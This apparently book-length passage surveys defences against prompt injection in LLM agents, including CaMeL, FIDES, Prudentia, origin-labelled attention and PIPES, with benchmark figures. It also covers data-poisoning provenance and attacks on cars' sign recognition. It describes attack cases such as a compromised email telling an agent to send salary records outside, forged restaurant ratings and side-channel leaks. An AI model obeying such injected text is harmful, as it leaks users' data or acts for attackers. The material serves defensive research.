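EchoLeak was a prompt injection, but the official records classify it by its result. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, Microsoft and the US National Vulnerability Database list it as information disclosure, though Microsoft rated its severity 9.3 out of 10 and the database rated it 7.5. *Trust No AI* also sorts prompt injections by whether they harm confidentiality, integrity or availability.

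Classifying attacks by result makes sense for the people who have to deal with the consequences. A company that has lost customer data needs to know whose data it was and whom to inform, however the thief got in. But this classification can mislead engineers, who may treat the incident as a leak, block the outgoing address and leave the assistant open to another injection by email. Classifying only by method doesn't show how serious an attack is, because the same injection is a nuisance in an assistant that manages a shopping list and a serious threat in one that can read a company's files.

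System prompt extraction is hard to classify for the same reason. A user who talks a chatbot into revealing its instructions attacks its integrity by making it act against its developer's wishes, but does so to obtain a secret. Membership inference is more clearly an attack on confidentiality, because the attacker may do no more than ask ordinary questions and measure the answers, without making the model do anything wrong.

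An incident report could record both integrity and confidentiality failures by listing each rule that the attack broke, in order. For EchoLeak, the first entry would be that a stranger's text directed a trusted assistant, and the second would be that private data left the company. Engineers who had fixed only the second problem could then see that the first still needed fixing.

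## Defences that track the origin of input or check it against other sources

An email assistant is safer if its security doesn't depend on the model recognising a stranger's instructions. In **information-flow control**, software labels each piece of data with its source or who may see it, and keeps the labels attached as the agent copies and combines data. It uses the labels to enforce rules about what the data may influence and where it may go. Training makes a model less likely to obey an injection, but these rules apply even when it does.

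### One request through CaMeL

Debenedetti and colleagues built this into an agent design called CaMeL in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). Willison welcomed the Google DeepMind paper in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (2025), after two and a half years of what he called "alarmingly little progress".

As *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains, CaMeL divides the agent's work between two models and an interpreter. A planning model takes the user's request and writes a short program. A reading model extracts information from emails and other untrusted text, but has no tools. The interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and makes the tool calls. Before each call, it applies a policy that allows or denies the call based on the data's labels.

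Suppose a user writes, "Send Anna the document she asks for in her latest email." The planning model sees this sentence but not the email, and writes a five-step plan.

| Step | Result | Source label | Who may read the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look up Anna's address | Her address | The user's contacts | The user |
| Fetch her latest email | The email | Anna | The user, Anna |
| Have the reading model find the document's name | "Lease" | Anna | The user, Anna |
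| Fetch the document with that name | The lease | The user's files, Anna | The user, Anna |
| Send the document to Anna's address | | | |

Suppose someone has broken into Anna's account and added an instruction to send the user's salary records to an outside address. The reading model may follow the instruction, but it can only return text, which the interpreter treats as the name of a document. The plan has no step that sends anything to another address.

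The reading model could still return "Salary records" as the name. A fixed plan alone would then send those records to Anna's account, which the attacker controls. The labels prevent this if the policy allows an email only when every recipient has permission to read its contents. Only the user has permission to read the salary records, so the interpreter blocks the call.

When the agent combines data, the result keeps a record of all the sources, and only people who could read every part may read it. If Anna and Ben may read one file and Ben and Carla may read another, only Ben may read a summary of both.

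AgentDojo is a public set of 97 everyday agent tasks and 629 attack cases. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* reports that CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and that no attack of the kind CaMeL covers succeeded. CaMeL used nearly three times as many tokens as the undefended agent.

The drop in completed tasks is much larger for some kinds of work. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) found that CaMeL completed 37.5% of AgentDojo's banking tasks with its policies on, about half as many as with them off. Many of these tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which the policies are designed to prevent.

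*The LLMbda Calculus* also identifies a gap in CaMeL. When a plan fails, the planning model tries again using the error message. These retries run outside the interpreter, so each one starts without labels even though the message may contain untrusted data. The paper's own system has a formal proof that its labels follow the data. It completed about as many banking tasks as CaMeL did without policies, and 2 of 1,296 attacks against it succeeded.

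### When the plan depends on what the agent reads

*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) points out that CaMeL's plan can't depend on what the tools return. That rules out requests such as "read my last three emails, and if one proposes a meeting, add it to my calendar".

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* presents FIDES, a Microsoft system that chooses its steps one at a time. When a tool returns untrusted text, the software stores it in a variable and shows the planning model only the variable's name. The model can pass the variable to another tool, or have a separate model without tools answer a question about its contents. If the planning model opens the variable, its own context then counts as untrusted, as under Biba's low-water-mark policy, and FIDES blocks consequential actions such as payments.

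For the meeting request, FIDES can restrict the separate model to answering yes or no. The planning model is allowed to see that answer, because a single yes or no can't contain an instruction. If the answer is yes, the separate model extracts the details into another variable, which is passed directly to the calendar tool. The sender of a hostile email can therefore create a false appointment, but can't make the agent forward the user's mail.

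The researchers tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o, without the yes-or-no restriction. The table shows the share of tasks completed when there was no attack and, from separate runs, the number of successful injections after the researchers removed misjudged cases by hand.

| Agent | Office tasks | Travel | Banking | Slack | Successful injections |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% | 152 |
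| Ordinary agent with labels and policies | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% | 0 |
| FIDES with policies | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% | 0 |

Some of the tasks were lost because GPT-4o handled variables poorly. With the stronger model o1, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks instead of 41%.

The zeros depend on accurate labels. The researchers had the advantage of knowing the attacks, and they labelled a field as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it. A company deploying such an agent has to decide which fields to distrust before it knows where attacks will come from.

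Following the rules doesn't guarantee a sensible decision either. In one task, the user asked the agent to change a password if it found a suspicious transaction. FIDES had hidden the transactions' descriptions, so the model judged by the amounts alone and changed the password. The change broke no policy, and the benchmark counted the task as completed.

Many products already ask the user to approve each consequential action, and labels can reduce how often they ask. In Kolluri and colleagues' tests with the o3-mini model, an ordinary agent needed about 48 approvals across all the AgentDojo tasks it completed, while FIDES needed about 19 and completed a similar share of tasks. Their improved version of FIDES, Prudentia, tells the planning model what the policies are. It completed 59.1% of tasks without any approval, compared with 50.1% for FIDES and 24.3% for the ordinary agent.

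Prudentia can also ask the user to endorse a whole text. If an email contains a to-do list with ten items, the user can approve the email once instead of approving ten actions. But endorsement makes everything in the email trusted, so a user who skims the list may also approve an eleventh item that an attacker added.

### Simpler designs

Some agents don't need an interpreter and a full set of labels. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes six simpler designs based on the principle that once an agent has read untrusted input, that input must not be able to trigger a consequential action.

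| Design | How it works | What an attacker can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Nothing through the results |
| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its tool calls before it reads anything untrusted | Change the content of a call, such as the text of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a restricted answer | Get their own document misclassified |
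| Dual model | The planning model handles untrusted text only through variables | Change what a variable contains |
| Code, then execute | The planning model writes a complete program, as in CaMeL | Change what a variable contains |
| Context minimisation | The software deletes the user's request before the model writes its reply | Influence the database query or tool call made from the request |

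For example, an agent that collects invoices can have a separate model judge whether each file is an invoice. A hostile file can be wrongly included among the invoices, but it can't make the agent open other files. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think general-purpose agents are unlikely to provide reliable guarantees with current models, and recommend building agents for narrower jobs.

### What the guarantees leave out

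If a user asks an agent protected by CaMeL to email today's schedule to their boss, a malicious calendar entry can't add a recipient, but it can rewrite the schedule. Debenedetti and colleagues explicitly exclude this kind of harm from what CaMeL is meant to prevent. FIDES has the same weakness, since an attacker can use an email to instruct the separate model to return an empty summary.

*Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* gives a formal condition for the missing protection, which it calls **judgment integrity**. Let *q* be the user's request, *d* the untrusted material the agent has to assess, and *J*(*q*, *d*) its verdict. An attacker adds some text *δ* to the material. If *δ* is irrelevant to the task, the verdict must stay the same:

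*J*(*q*, *d* ⊕ *δ*) = *J*(*q*, *d*)

According to the paper, CaMeL fully protects the origin of instructions and the flow of data, but doesn't protect the agent's judgment. Hiding text in a variable works when the agent only needs to pass it along, such as an address, but not when the agent has to read it, such as a paper it is reviewing.

It isn't clear how the condition applies to lies. The paper calls an addition irrelevant if it doesn't change the correct answer, and a sentence praising a submission clearly qualifies. If the submitter invents an experimental result, the work is no better, but a careful reviewer who can't repeat the experiment may reasonably give it a higher score. An agent could meet the condition for empty praise and still accept the invented result.

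CaMeL also assumes that its tools are not malicious, which is a strong assumption for agents that install add-ons written by strangers. If a plan calls a malicious tool, the attacker's code runs even when the plan itself is correct. The same paper cites a campaign that planted hundreds of malicious add-ons for the agent OpenClaw, some of them posing as trading or productivity tools, to steal passwords and cryptocurrency.

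*Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) lists manipulated output as one of three gaps in CaMeL. Another is that CaMeL trusts the user's prompt. If a user pastes text from a website into the request, the planning model treats a stranger's words as the user's own. The third is side channels, through which an agent's behaviour reveals a secret that it never sends. For example, if a plan opens a public web page only when a private email contains the word "merger", the page's owner can learn from the visit that the email contained it. Debenedetti and colleagues themselves demonstrated two side channels in CaMeL, and FIDES doesn't block this kind of leak either.

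### Tests with adaptive attacks

Defences that train or filter a model often looked strong until researchers designed attacks against them. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses* warns that the published results for CaMeL, FIDES and similar systems come mostly from fixed sets of attacks, so they could be misleading in the same way.

The paper, from a company that develops agent security tools, reports an adaptive test of Progent, which uses a language model to work out its permissions and may update them as the agent runs. The attack described the harmful action as a routine step that the user had already authorised, in the hope that this model would permit it. The researchers ran the test three times on 24 AgentDojo tasks, using a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, as the agent.

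| | No defence | Progent, standard attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |
| User's tasks completed under attack | 45.2% | 27.1% | 25.8% |

The adaptive attack did slightly worse than the standard one. The researchers suspect that its milder wording also made the agent less likely to obey. If so, the low figure is due as much to a weak attack as to a strong defence. Fei and colleagues' forged notice, which got an attacker's account number into Progent's permissions through a summary, was far more effective. Neither test involved CaMeL or FIDES. In those systems a language model doesn't write the policies, so an attacker would probably have to look for wrong labels, side channels or harmful actions that the policies allow.

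### Marking origin inside the model

CaMeL and FIDES limit what a fooled model can do. Other researchers have tried to make the model harder to fool by building each token's origin into the model's calculations. Standard models represent a word the same way whoever wrote it, but *ASIDE* (2025) represents it differently depending on whether it is part of an instruction or part of the data.

Zhang, Huang and Gu (2026), in *Origin Is All You Need*, use four labels: the system prompt, the model's own earlier output, the user's input and other trusted text, and untrusted outside text. The application assigns the labels, so an attacker can't change them by typing a forged marker. The model adds a vector for the label to each token's usual vector, and the labels also affect attention. When token *i* attends to token *j*, the score becomes

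*qᵢ* · *kⱼ* / √*d* + *B*(*rᵢ*, *rⱼ*)

The first term is the usual attention score, *rᵢ* and *rⱼ* are the two tokens' labels, and *B* is a table of adjustments that the model learns. Training starts with a large negative adjustment wherever the model's output or the user's text attends to untrusted text.

In the toy version of the tomato example, the sentence about basil seeds got 40% of the attention, and the model called the shopping-list tool with a probability of about 60%. An adjustment of −5 multiplies the sentence's weight relative to the user's request by *e*⁻⁵, or 0.0067. The sentence then gets about 0.4% of the attention, and the probability of a tool call falls to 12%.

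Zhang and colleagues added origin labels to four existing models. On three sets of attacks unlike those in training, the original Llama 3 8B followed the attacker 17–24% of the time. Training without the labels reduced this to 0.3–8.6%, and the same training with the labels reduced it to at most 0.03%. An attacker who could read the weights and optimise the text against them succeeded 50.7% of the time on the original model and 1.4% on the model trained with labels.

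When the researchers switched off the attention adjustments in the finished Llama model, attacks from the three sets succeeded 68–90% of the time, far more often than on the original. The model had evidently come to rely on the adjustments, so a mistake in the labels could leave it vulnerable to attack.

That matters because the researchers labelled the training examples unusually precisely, marking the injected instruction as untrusted and the document around it as trusted. A real application can only label a whole web page as coming from outside, so the advice on tomatoes and the sentence about basil would get the same label. The model would then suppress both, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge. Their test of usefulness doesn't measure this loss because it used general requests instead of tasks with outside documents.

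### Combining origin with expectation

An agent that needs outside text can instead check whether each source provides only the kind of information it should. *PIPES* (Kariyappa, Klingler and Suh, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent for mild rice noodles from the highest-rated restaurant. One restaurant is rated 4.5 and the attacker's is rated 3.9. The attacker can edit the tags that describe their own food, and uses them to claim that the platform has raised their rating to 4.9. The agent accepts the claim and orders from the attacker. A safeguard that reviews the agent's actions does not flag the order, because the user asked for the highest-rated restaurant.

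PIPES, developed at NVIDIA, has a language model check each part of a tool's reply before the agent reads it. The model checks whether each part contains the kind of content expected there and whether it overrides data from a higher-ranking source. For example, a restaurant's tags should describe its food, and its text must not override the platform's own data. A false rating in the restaurant's tags fails both checks, so the software removes it. Louck and colleagues use a similar idea when they test whether a publisher has standing to make a claim.

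Emails and web pages can be about anything, so PIPES uses the agent's recent steps to predict what they will contain. If the agent opened the inbox to find a login code from GitHub, PIPES predicts an email from GitHub containing a code. It can also use the sender's identity if the mail software has authenticated it.

The researchers gave an automated attacker ten attempts at each task and let it see the defence's reasoning. The table gives averages for an agent based on Gemma 4 31B. VitaBench covers orders and bookings, and AgentDyn covers shopping, programming and everyday tasks.

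| Defence | Successful attacks, VitaBench | Successful attacks, AgentDyn | Tasks completed without an attack, AgentDyn |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.4% | 80.0% | 96.7% |
| Review of each action | 38.6% | 3.3% | 80.0% |
| PromptArmor, which removes suspected injections | 19.1% | 48.3% | 96.7% |
| DRIFT, which plans first and checks for deviations | 17.9% | 5.0% | 81.7% |
| PIPES | 2.8% | 1.7% | 100% |

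Reviewing actions worked much less well on VitaBench, probably because a wrong order looks similar to a right one. With GPT-5.6 Luna as the agent, PIPES lowered the average across both benchmarks from 21.6% to 1.1%. The AgentDyn results come from only 60 attacks, and each attacker controlled just one part of one reply.

PIPES checks whether a source has the authority to make a claim, not whether the claim is true. This covers part of what judgment integrity requires, but a source can still lie about its own affairs. For example, a restaurant has the authority to describe its own noodles, so it can pass the check while calling a very spicy dish mild.

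### Proving where training data came from

If a dataset's publisher lists a cryptographic hash for every file, a developer can discard any file that has changed since publication. This defeats the expired-domain attack, but the developer also loses pictures that a website has harmlessly resized, so the dataset shrinks over time.

An attacker who breaks into the publisher's server could replace the list of hashes too. To guard against this, the publisher can sign the list with a private key kept elsewhere. Anyone with the matching public key can then check the signature, and an attacker without the private key cannot sign a replacement list.

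Hashes and signatures don't show whether data was already poisoned when it was hashed or signed. If Wikipedia signed a snapshot that contained a well-timed malicious edit, the signature would still be valid. If a news page had a poisoned comment under the article when it was hashed, the hash would still match. A contractor can also sign poisoned examples that they wrote. A signature on a finished model shows who released it, but not whether it has a backdoor.

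A record of who supplied each example is useful even when nobody can tell which examples are poisoned. After an incident, the developer can remove everything from one contributor and retrain. The developer can also limit how much each account may supply. If the limit is ten documents, an attacker needs 25 accounts to plant 250.

Source records could also extend Levine and Feizi's voting defence. In the earlier example, 50 classifiers voted on a sign, and ten poisoned images could not change the answer. If the developer put all of a contributor's images in the same part of the training set, a dishonest contributor could corrupt only one vote, however many images they poisoned. The answer would then be safe against ten dishonest contributors. Grouping images by contributor fails if one person can open hundreds of accounts. It might also leave each classifier with too narrow a selection of images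 to learn from.

Checking content against an independent source can catch honest mistakes as well as lies. Alber and colleagues compared a model's medical answers with a database, and a developer could check training text the same way. This requires a reliable reference, though, and none exists for a planted preference for Citroën over Renault.

### Checking road signs without knowing who put them up

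A camera image doesn't show who put up a sign. Certified patch defences can prevent a small sticker from making a car misread a genuine sign, but they can't distinguish a genuine sign from a good copy. The car can only check whether the sign is consistent with information from other sources.

Maps help most against hidden signs. If the map shows a stop sign that the camera can't find, the car can stop anyway, and stopping by mistake usually delays it by a few seconds. Fake signs are harder to catch this way, because an unmapped sign may be new. Suppose the road authority has added a stop sign since the last map update at one junction in 1,000, and someone has put up a convincing fake at one in a million. An unmapped stop sign is then 1,000 times more likely to be real than fake, and a car that ignored it would almost always be wrong. On a motorway, where there are hardly any real stop signs,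 an unmapped one is grounds for suspicion.

Another sensor helps if the attack affects only the camera, so lidar exposes a projected pedestrian but not a printed poster. A second camera with an infrared-blocking filter would record a sign without the attacker's infrared pattern, while the first camera kept its night vision.

A car can also check whether a sign's size and position are consistent over time. As the car halves its distance to a real sign, the sign's width in the image doubles and its physical location stays the same. A stop sign that appears in an advertisement for half a second fails this test if the check lasts longer than that, but a printed poster passes.

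The earlier example of an approach with 20 independent frames shows the drawback of requiring more frames. The table shows how often each attack would succeed.

| Frames in which the car must detect a sign | Hiding attack that works in 90% of frames | False sign that works in 10% of frames | False sign that works in 90% of frames |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 1 of 20 | 12% | 88% | Almost 100% |
| At least 5 of 20 | 96% | 4% | Almost 100% |

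The stricter rule stops weak false signs but makes real signs much easier to hide. A car with a map could use both rules, accepting a mapped sign after one frame and any other sign only after five. Even so, it would accept DiffSign's false 5 km/h sign, which worked in at least 96.6% of frames.

A road authority could publish a digitally signed list of its road signs so that cars could check a sign's origin. The list would have to include every temporary sign within minutes of its being put up, and it would still miss signs held by road workers.
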